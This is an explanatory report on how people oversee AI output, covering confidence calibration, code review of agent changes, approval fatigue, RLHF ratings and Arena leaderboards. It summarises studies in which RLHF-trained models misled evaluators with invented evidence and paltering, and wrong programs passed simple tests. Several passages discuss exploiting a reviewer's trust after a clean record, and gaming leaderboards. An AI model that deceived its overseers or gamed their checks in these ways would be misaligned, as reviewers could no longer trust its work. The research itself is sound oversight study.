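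But calibration alone isn't enough, because a reviewer also needs the stated confidence to vary with the risk of error. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right. If it labels every answer "90% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer with time for 20 checks still has to choose at random and will reach two errors on average. Now suppose it labels 80 answers "98% sure" and the other 20 "58% sure", and both figures are accurate. If she checks those 20, she will reach 8.4 of the ten errors on average.

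The system therefore needs an internal signal that tracks its errors, and wording that reflects that signal. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with 23 open models in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, and the percentages they gave when asked were the worst. The models tended to give multiples of five, and sometimes gave less than 25% for a question with four options, even though a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

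The internal probabilities were much less useful for open questions. In a smaller test, they differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 54 percentage points, compared with 49 for the models' hedged wording. One reason is that the probability of a string of words partly reflects how natural the wording is, so a fluent answer can get a high probability even if it is wrong. Most of what overseers read is more like an answer to an open question than an answer on a multiple-choice exam. The models were small or medium-sized, and calibration improved with size, so the leading systems may do better.

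Training models to follow instructions made their internal probabilities less calibrated but improved the calibration of the confidence they put into words. A developer who measures only one could easily miss a problem with the other.

Readers also have to understand the wording as intended. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten native speakers of each language how sure an AI seemed to be when it used various phrases. They answered with ranges, which were typically 23 points wide in English. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most hesitant phrases than speakers of several other languages did, while Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. Yet Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on confident phrases more in Japanese than in English. The two studies used different people and phrases, but together they suggest that a reader's impression of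 how sure a system is doesn't determine whether she will look the answer up.

Someone also has to test the calibration on the kind of work the overseer reviews and repeat the test when the model changes. An average can hide differences between tasks. The test needs outputs that people have already checked for correctness, so calibrated confidence can reduce verification but can't replace all of it.

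Finally, the overseer has to respond to doubt by checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing people how uncertain an AI was about the relations between the parts of its answer led them to open fewer links and do fewer web searches. They also reported relying more on the AI, including on the uncertainty information it showed. They seem to have used the warning as a substitute for checking, when it should have prompted them to check.

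## Code review and the supervision of agents

A reviewer who doubts a function can run it, which should make code easier to verify than prose. But a run tests only the cases somebody thought to try, and a reviewer can usually approve a change without running anything.

### One change from request to approval

Suppose an online shop's refunds ignore discount codes, so customers get back more than they paid. A developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent changes the function that calculates an item's refund so that it subtracts the discount. It also adds a test in which a customer returns one $20 item bought with a $6 discount. The function gives $14, and the test passes.

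However, the shop's program calls this function once for each item in an order. If a customer returns three $20 items bought with a single $6 discount, the program subtracts the discount three times and refunds $42 instead of $54.

The agent asks for permission to run commands as it works. The developer can inspect each command, approve it at a glance, or turn on automatic approval so that the agent no longer asks. None of these choices would expose the fault, because every command is harmless. When the agent finishes, she can read the changed lines, try some refunds herself, or accept the agent's report that the bug is gone.

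She then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the main program. The project's automated tests run again and pass because none of them covers a discounted order with several items. A second developer reviews the request. He sees a description, a green tick for the tests, and a *diff*, which shows the lines added and removed. The new lines look right. He could find the fault only by opening the file that calls the function or trying a refund for three items.

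He has reasons to do neither. The tests passed, and his colleague has presumably looked at the change. She may have looked less carefully because she knew he would review it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a similar scene, with a compact diff and passing tests, and notes that the record may not show whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour. Here the agent wrote both the fix and the new test, so both miss the same case.

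### Two patches, one said to be human

Reviewers may also be influenced by who they think wrote the code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, ran an experiment with 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and analysed the 93 usable responses. Each participant saw four real security flaws in Java programs. For each flaw, they chose between a patch from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing that AI had written either.

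After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, then let them switch.

| Stated author of the patch they had chosen | Students switched | Professionals switched | All switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 6.3% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| AI | 19.0% | 7.1% | 17.2% |

Some people changed their minds even when the label favoured their choice, so the label itself probably explains about 11 percentage points of the switching. Professionals made two switches out of 28 in each row, which is too few to show that they ignore such labels. In 73% of their explanations for the second choice, participants didn't comment on who had written the patches.

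The researchers had confirmed that every patch worked, so switching did no harm. The experiment shows that students preferred human work, but not whether the label helps or hinders people in finding faults.

How participants used the test results may matter more for oversight. They knew that both patches had passed the relevant tests. Students mentioned security in 49% of the reasons they gave for their first choice, but professionals in only 27%. Professionals more often mentioned good coding practices. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals trusted the tests and assumed the patches were correct. That worked here because the patches were sound, but a reviewer who did the same with the refund function would approve the fault.

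Participants also said that readability (86%) and added comments (82%) had influenced them. Both make code easier to check, but they are also surface cues.

### Wrong suggestions and hard code

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. The researchers also varied how complex the code was and whether they labelled the revision as coming from a human or an AI.

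The label had no statistically supported effect on people's decisions, but people accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The theory of heuristic processing would predict more reliance on an easy cue for complex code, but there was no supported evidence that the label mattered more there.

This is some of the most relevant evidence on code review, because the outcome was the decision a real reviewer makes. It suggests that people let errors through mainly because checking is hard, and that changing the stated author may do little to help. But the label "AI" alone carries much less reputation than the name of a particular model, and failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

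The code author's rank did affect reviewers in another experiment. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code. They randomly described each piece's author as a junior or very senior engineer, and as having used AI or not.

The AI label made no detectable difference. The senior title raised ratings of the code by about 0.15 standard deviations and ratings of its author's competence by about 0.18. Engineers also rated the same code as more secure when a senior engineer had supposedly written it.

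Yet the engineers left about as many comments on "senior" code as on "junior" code, so the cue improved their opinion without visibly reducing their scrutiny. Comment counts are a crude measure of scrutiny, though. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but the researchers didn't report how many each engineer found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one.

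The engineers' familiarity with AI may explain why that label had no effect, since 97.8% of them used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues describe a study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. That penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message accompanying the code.

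### Longer looks at labelled code

Reviewers may treat code differently when it is labelled as AI-generated, yet reach the same decisions about it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but each participant saw some passages labelled as generated by a fictional AI tool, which therefore had no reputation.

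Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it had the label. They spent about 15 more seconds (60% longer) on a complex 25-line passage and about 5 more seconds on a six-line passage with nested conditions, but the label made no meaningful difference on very short passages. This fits the earlier finding that readers of health advice looked more often at answers labelled as AI-written.

The jumps between the points where reviewers' eyes rested didn't change in length. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but weren't more thorough.

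That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Someone who reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but has checked it more. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of its bugs. The files in their own study contained planted faults, but they didn't measure how many the reviewers found.

Besides naming a source, the label highlighted the passage and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen reviewers used the prompt, some to understand the code and others to check that it matched the prompt. The second use is a real check, but it can't catch a mistake in the prompt itself. The refund function, for example, does exactly what the developer asked for, which was to subtract the discount.

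None of these four experiments put a real model's name on the code or compared reviewers with and without a deadline. Iannone and colleagues propose using real model names as a next step, and expect patches from frontier models to do better than those from older or less reputable ones.

### What reviewers say they demand

Practitioners describe themselves as stricter than these experiments suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, using matching questions about pull requests written by humans and by AI. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them.

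| Answer | For human-written changes | For AI-written changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning through critical cases myself would be sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership would be a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

A check like "reasoning through critical cases" would catch the refund fault. Respondents also said they rely less on test coverage for AI-written changes, which makes sense if the agent wrote the tests.

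Survey respondents also placed less weight on the author's track record, and more on whether the change was small and how skilled the person prompting the AI was. In a companion paper from the same survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), respondents said that when a newcomer submits AI-written code, taking part in the review counts for more than the reputation on the newcomer's profile. If they act on this, reputation cues should have little influence on their reviews.

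Developers gave less reassuring answers about code they had asked an AI to write. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers. Of all respondents, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running the code, 44.8% said they read it but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skim it or run it at once. Only 26.7% said they used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately.

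Almost all respondents (99.1%) said they had at some point accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, though one such bug in a whole career would be enough to count. A more informative finding is that people who said they read carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53). Both answers are self-reported, so some of the link could reflect how conscientious people think they are.

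The two surveys don't contradict each other, because Rahman and colleagues asked about reviewing pull requests, while Latif and colleagues asked about using AI to write code. A reviewer may well be stricter with a stranger's AI-written change than with her own. If so, the reviewer of the refund change takes a risk in assuming that his colleague has read it.

### Why stated and actual scrutiny differ

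People answering a survey describe their standards, which they may not meet when ten review requests are waiting. The questions can also bias the answers, because someone asked about both human-written and AI-written changes can easily see that a careful professional ought to be stricter with one of them.

People also don't know exactly what they look at. Twenty of the 32 reviewers in the eye-tracking study said the label hadn't changed their approach, but they still tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. Many reviewers said they had been more thorough with labelled code, though their eye movements didn't clearly confirm this. Butler and colleagues mention an earlier eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's profile picture and only 2% reported doing so. A survey can't measure the influence of a cue that reviewers don't notice they are using.

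Reviewers can also mean different things by "careful". Khojah and colleagues found that company policies often require extra care with AI-written code without specifying what a reviewer should do. Some participants checked the logic, while others expected AI to get the logic right and looked mainly at style. A person in the second group could miss the refund fault and still honestly report a careful review.

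Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools. Some read every generated file before running anything. Others judged the work almost entirely by using the finished application, without reading the code. When the observers asked the developers to explain, fix or change part of what they had just built, three couldn't find the relevant code.

Some developers accepted code for reasons that had little to do with trust. One kept output he doubted because he had already paid for the tokens, the units by which AI companies charge. A survey respondent merged a change after only skimming it because the model's summary listed the edge cases it had supposedly handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the respondent wrote. More suspicion might have helped the respondent, but not the developer who already doubted the output.

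Experiments can understate scrutiny as well. Participants won't have to maintain the code or explain its failures to customers, and they may know nothing about the program it belongs to. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Tang and colleagues of 28 students, in which learning that an AI had written the code led to more checking of some kinds and better repairs. Telling people that an AI wrote the code may help more when they have to make it work than when they only have to give an opinion on it.

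### Pull requests without a human reviewer

Records from public projects show what reviewers did outside an experiment, but only if someone wrote it down. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, analysed pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents, 61.4% had no recorded review.

That figure reflects the projects more than how people treat agents. The researchers also compared agents' pull requests with human ones in code repositories that had both. The last two rows below show their counts, recalculated as shares of all pull requests.

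| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | Humans, shared repositories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review by at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, people reviewed about 30% of the pull requests written by agents and about the same share of those written by humans. Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get some review, but only because AI reviewers covered more of them. The reliability of those AI reviewers is a separate question.

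About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. Duma and colleagues classed most of the other comments as human review, but this category includes remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks". The share of pull requests that a person examined closely may therefore be well below 30%.

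But a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything. The figures also include proposals that projects may have rejected, so they don't show how much unreviewed agent code was merged. Where reviewers did discuss AI-written code, they seem to have put in more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

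### How a clean record ends the checking

A reviewer who sees many good changes from the same agent has a reason to check less. In the earlier example of the checking rule, a check found 80% of errors and was worth doing if more than 5% of outputs were wrong. Suppose a reviewer starts with a rough estimate that one in ten changes from a new agent will be faulty, and gives that estimate the weight of ten past cases. After ten reviews without a fault, her estimate falls to one in twenty, or 5%, which is the break-even point, so she stops checking.

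Now suppose the agent actually gets 12% of changes wrong. Her reviews find a fault in 9.6% of changes, so she has a 36% chance of seeing ten clean ones in a row. If she only skims and finds 40% of faults, the chance rises to 61%. The less carefully she reviews, the better the agent's record looks, and the sooner she feels entitled to stop. Once she stops, she has no new reviews to correct her estimate of the agent's error rate.

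The model assumes she follows a strict rule, which real reviewers don't. None of the code studies here followed the same reviewers through a long run of good changes, so the actual speed of the decline is unknown. Reviewers may have the same habit with people, as some of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they review changes less thoroughly when they come from colleagues they know or from more senior ones.

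Permission requests quickly build up a record of harmless actions. An agent might ask sixty times during one task, and if working out what each command would do takes a minute, checking them all takes an hour. Nearly every request is harmless, so nearly every check seems wasted. People therefore tend to approve requests with less and less attention, which is called *approval fatigue*. A person who approves all sixty without reading them provides no more protection than automatic approval, and she has less time left to examine the result.

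But automatic approval also removes the chance to stop an irreversible action. A later review can correct the refund function before it reaches customers, but it can't restore a deleted database that had no backup. The agent's record may be irrelevant to that risk, since two hundred correct file edits don't show that it can delete data safely. Jarmak argues for widening an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence about another. This is the reference-class problem again, and it also matters for security, because a good record can help a harmful change get past review.

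### From approving steps to stepping in

Developers who stop approving every step may still be supervising. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers started from a framework that the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed for people who oversee machines such as autopilots and industrial robots.

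The developers often didn't watch the agent while it ran, as Sheridan's supervisor does. They described waiting as a separate stage, in which they set up another agent or did something unrelated. One said he sometimes watched YouTube. Another read the agent's output for a while, left, came back, and stopped the agent if something seemed badly wrong. They mostly evaluated its work after it had finished, by reading the changes, running tests or trying the new feature.

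Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions. Developers said that a detailed plan let them stop watching agents as they worked. They specified which files an agent could change, what it must leave alone, and what conditions the result had to meet. One developer reported leaving agents to run for days.

On a favourable reading, experienced users move from approving each step to intervening when needed, and so put their effort where it finds more errors. The refund example supports this, since sixty careful approvals would have missed the fault, but a planned test of an order with several items would have caught it.

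A developer has to notice a problem before she can step in. If she waits for the agent to finish, she sees nothing until the end, when she may have hundreds of lines to review. Latif and colleagues observed one developer who rightly stopped his agent in the middle of a task because its reasoning had gone wrong, but who later couldn't find a small bug in the finished code.

Programming experience may help people do the final review well. In Latif and colleagues' survey, 10% to 13% of developers with up to seven years of programming experience said they thoroughly read every line, compared with half or slightly more of those with eight years or more. This comparison is based on years of programming, though, and most of these developers had used AI assistants for less than two years. Seeing one agent succeed over a long period could make people review its work less thoroughly.

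Park and colleagues' study can't show whether the favourable reading is right, because it included only experienced, regular users of agents, with no beginners for comparison, and the researchers didn't count missed faults. Usage logs alone couldn't show this either. If experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted more often, they might be supervising more skilfully, or they might be giving their agents harder tasks that go wrong more often. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to plant faults in agents' work and compare how many faults people catch when they approve each step with how many they catch when they intervene only as needed.

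## Ratings, training data and public leaderboards

An annotator who picks the worse of two answers can do wider damage than a code reviewer who misses a fault in one program, because developers use annotators' choices to train models that answer millions of people. Public leaderboards use the same kind of choice to rank models, and the ranking becomes a reputation cue for other overseers.

### From a choice to a training signal

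Suppose an annotator has two minutes to compare two answers about a drug's side effects. Answer A is accurate and plainly written. Answer B is longer and neatly formatted but leaves out a serious side effect. She picks B. The developer records the question, the two answers and her choice, but not whether she opened a source.

The developer then trains a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score, on thousands of these records until the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well. The whole process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

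The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that one side wins depend on the difference between two scores. If we split that difference into quality and style, the chance that a rater prefers A is

*1 / (1 + e^−(a × q + b × s))*

Here *q* is A's lead in quality and *s* is its lead in style, and either can be negative. The weights *a* and *b* describe how much raters care about quality and style, respectively. Suppose A is one unit better in quality and one unit worse in style.

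| Raters | Weight on quality (*a*) | Weight on style (*b*) | Chance that A wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge mostly by quality | 2 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Judge mostly by style | 0.7 | 1.2 | 38% |

These weights are made up. Hurry could plausibly move raters from the first row towards the second, because they can see style at a glance but have to check quality. But nobody seems to have estimated both weights for the same annotators with and without a deadline.

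The reward model reproduces whatever weights the choices give to style and quality. An extra unit of style makes up for losing a quarter of a unit of quality in the first row and 1.7 units in the second. If tidy formatting is also easier to learn than pharmacology, training on the second set of choices will mostly produce tidier answers.

### Why more raters don't fix it

With the weights in the second row, a developer who asks more people and takes the majority view is more likely to get the wrong result. A wins 38% of the time with one rater, 20% with 11 raters and less than 1% with 101.

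Averaging removes differences that cancel out. If half the raters liked B's style and the other half disliked it just as much, A would win 38% of the votes from the first half and 87% from the second. A would then win 62% overall, so the majority of a large group would almost always pick A.

Real votes reflect some tastes that cancel out across users and some that don't. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much weight users gave to features such as emoji and length in 115,396 English-language votes from Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. About 46% of users disliked emoji, so tastes in emoji largely cancelled out. Only 9% preferred shorter answers, so the overall preference for longer answers remained.

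A language model scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. When two answers were otherwise alike, the average voter preferred one that scored 10 to one that scored 7 only 57% of the time, and one that scored 7 to one that scored 3 73% of the time. An answer that was one standard deviation longer than the other won 60% of the time. Together, these estimates imply that an answer that scored 10 would lose slightly more often than it won against one that scored 7 but was one standard deviation longer.

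Voters therefore seem to penalize glaring errors but not smaller ones. We can't tell from the votes whether people missed the smaller errors or noticed them and didn't mind. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, though this depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Mistakes by the model that scored the answers could also make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

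Many conversations contain little to verify. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found that most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, but nine of those had an error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits Arena voters favored. Structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) scored higher than factual correctness (0.11) and confident statements (0.10), while admitting limitations or uncertainty counted against an answer (−0.05). These traits often occur together, so the figures don't measure each trait's separate effect. When Fradkin and colleagues held accuracy, length and formatting constant, assertive wording no longer helped with the average voter, and tentative wording hurt only a little.

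### Confident answers and missed errors

Confident wording can do more harm when raters are supposed to be looking for mistakes. In an early study of this, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by the language models of the time. One group gave each text an overall score and another marked specific errors. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

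The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models write more assertively or more cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in these answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
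| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Assertive answers had the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at about one eleventh of the researchers' rate for assertive answers and more than half of it for cautious ones. These ratios only approximate the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, because they judged more answers than the researchers did and may have marked some correct ones as wrong. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which may be why they had fewer errors.

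The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers set no deadline, but they paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, the median worker spent less than three minutes on each pair, with seven kinds of error to look for in each answer. Being paid per pair gives workers a reason to hurry even without a deadline, although the study didn't vary the pay to test this.

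Answers that sounded more assertive tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). Training on such scores could teach a model to sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This is only suggestive, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's output. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. They could consult the passage, and the model gave an argument for its answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and write tests for. Both groups saw outputs from before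 and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

| Source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
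| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were more convincing but hardly more correct. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In terms of the checking rule, training had reduced the chance that a check finds the error.

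The trained model's arguments contained more believable invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, the trained model misled people far less often, so the problem came mainly from the reward. Haste doesn't fully explain it, because the people whose judgements produced the first reward model had no time limit. All the evaluators in the study had a deadline, so it can't show how many more errors they would have caught with extra time. The study also used small models that are now old.

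*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later looked at which misleading tactics did the most harm after RLHF. In a simulated marketplace with an AI assistant, training nearly doubled the harm to buyers' decisions from *paltering*, which means misleading people with selective truths. Vague "weasel words" became less harmful. An annotator who checks each sentence of a paltering answer will find that it is true, so she has to notice what is missing to catch the problem.

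### Voting without names

Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes its design, in which visitors write their own prompts and see the models' names only after they vote. Constantin (2026) writes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, and that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026.

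Arena blinds voters by hiding the models' names. If voters could see them, some would probably favour a famous model, just as people gave a chatbot higher ratings when a description page oversold it. The extra votes would raise the model's rank, which would make it more famous still. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena also discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

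Blinding doesn't hide the length or formatting of an answer, and small advantages can matter because the top models are so close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings, put the leader at 1507 points in early September and the whole top ten above 1492. On the usual scale, where 400 points correspond to tenfold odds of winning, the leader would beat a model 15 points behind it about 52% of the time. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that making answers one standard deviation longer adds about 68 points. Without a correction for style, that would be enough to move a model past the entire top ten.

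### Correcting for style

Arena's team introduced such a correction in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model with a single strength for each model. The corrected version adds terms for the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists:

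*chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + b × s))*

The calculation estimates the strengths and the style weights together from all the votes, then ranks the models by strength alone. In the earlier example, A won only 38% of the time because of its plain style. If the calculation estimated *b* correctly at 1.2, A would rank higher, with a 67% chance of winning if both answers had the same style.

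The correction measures differences in length relative to the total, so a gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length mattered much more than the formatting features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

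Corrections can change models' rankings substantially. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. In the researchers' own analysis of about 127,000 votes, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

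The evidence doesn't show that correcting the ranking for formatting brings it closer to the truth. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't use votes. The uncorrected ranking agreed slightly better with all seven, though the differences could all be due to chance. For example, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.72 before the correction and 0.70 after it.

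One explanation is that better models also tend to structure their answers better. A longer answer about a drug may be longer because it includes the serious side effect. The correction then takes away credit that the model earned. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose randomised trials. Unlike ordinary votes, these could separate the two explanations by showing people the same content in different styles.

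Zilinskas and colleagues found a hint that voters rely on formatting more after a brief look. When people voted after a single exchange, as they did in almost 89% of votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30% higher odds of winning. In longer conversations, its odds were 7% higher. However, people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or tastes to begin with.

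A correction can also remove only the effects its designers measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also measured emoji and emotional tone. No version can reveal an error that voters miss, such as an invented citation nobody looks up.

### Recognising a model without its name

Blinding works only if voters can't guess who wrote an answer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the author of each piece from the text alone. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for 35% of those from the other eight labs.

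The clues were often small. GPT models used curly quotation marks and left out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude models put spaces around dashes and ended stories quietly. Gemini models used many adjectives and mixed curly and straight quotation marks. Correcting for length, headers, bold text and lists would leave most of these clues in place.

Exact versions were much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named the right model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. But a maker's reputation can influence a voter who doesn't know the version.

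A company's reputation can also benefit a competitor. Fable 5.2 and two other strong detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think these models may have picked up Claude's style by training on its outputs. A voter who trusts Claude could therefore vote for Kimi's answer because she thinks Claude wrote it.

It is unknown how often voters recognise a model by its writing, because the study tested AI detectors on fairly long texts, not people on chat replies. Ordinary voters are probably much worse at it than the detectors. But Arena reveals the models' names after every vote, which could teach regular voters each model's habits. A voter can also use a program. *InterPol* (2026) describes one that identifies a chosen model's answers from their text, which could help someone rig the votes.

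### Choosing which version to enter

A company can also raise its score in blind voting by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena leading up to the release of Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

Part of the gain from picking the best score is luck. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way. On average, the best of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

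LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that picks its best score benefits from this noise. LMArena also said that any company may enter as many versions as the site has room for.

Arena now limits the role of luck through its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. Arena marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in. If a company has an early score published, the model it releases must match the one tested. Companies can still test several versions privately.

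The other part of the gain comes from real differences between versions, so new votes don't remove it. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that Cohere's internal tests had rated about equally. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Choosing the higher-scoring version was good for users if voters preferred it for its accuracy, but if they preferred its style, the company had selected for style without training for it.

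Training on Arena data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The data brought little benefit on other tasks. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators consider it a good thing if testing and data help companies serve the preferences of millions of people. That argument is fair when satisfying a preference is the goal, as with a birthday poem, but less convincing for a medical question, where the user also wants the answer to be right and may not be able to tell whether it is.

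Arena has since begun to measure some faults separately. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's latest funding round, describes a new ranking based on whether models act without being asked, misattribute statements or falsely report a task as finished. In the first results, Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, behind several OpenAI models.

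## How the shortcuts can be exploited

A company that tests many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score is already taking advantage of overseers' shortcuts. Others who benefit from unchecked work can also exploit them by overselling a model, attaching a trusted name to their work, misstating who wrote something, or building a good record and then abusing it. How well these tactics work depends largely on how often somebody checks.

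### The inspection argument

Suppose a supplier can pass off bad work as good. It gains *g* if the work gets through, for example the money it saved by skipping its own tests, and loses *k* if the reviewer catches it. The reviewer checks a share *q* of the items, and a check finds the fault with probability *d*. The supplier's average gain from each bad item is

*(1 − q × d) × g − q × d × k*

Passing off bad work stops paying when

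*q ≥ g / (d × (g + k))*

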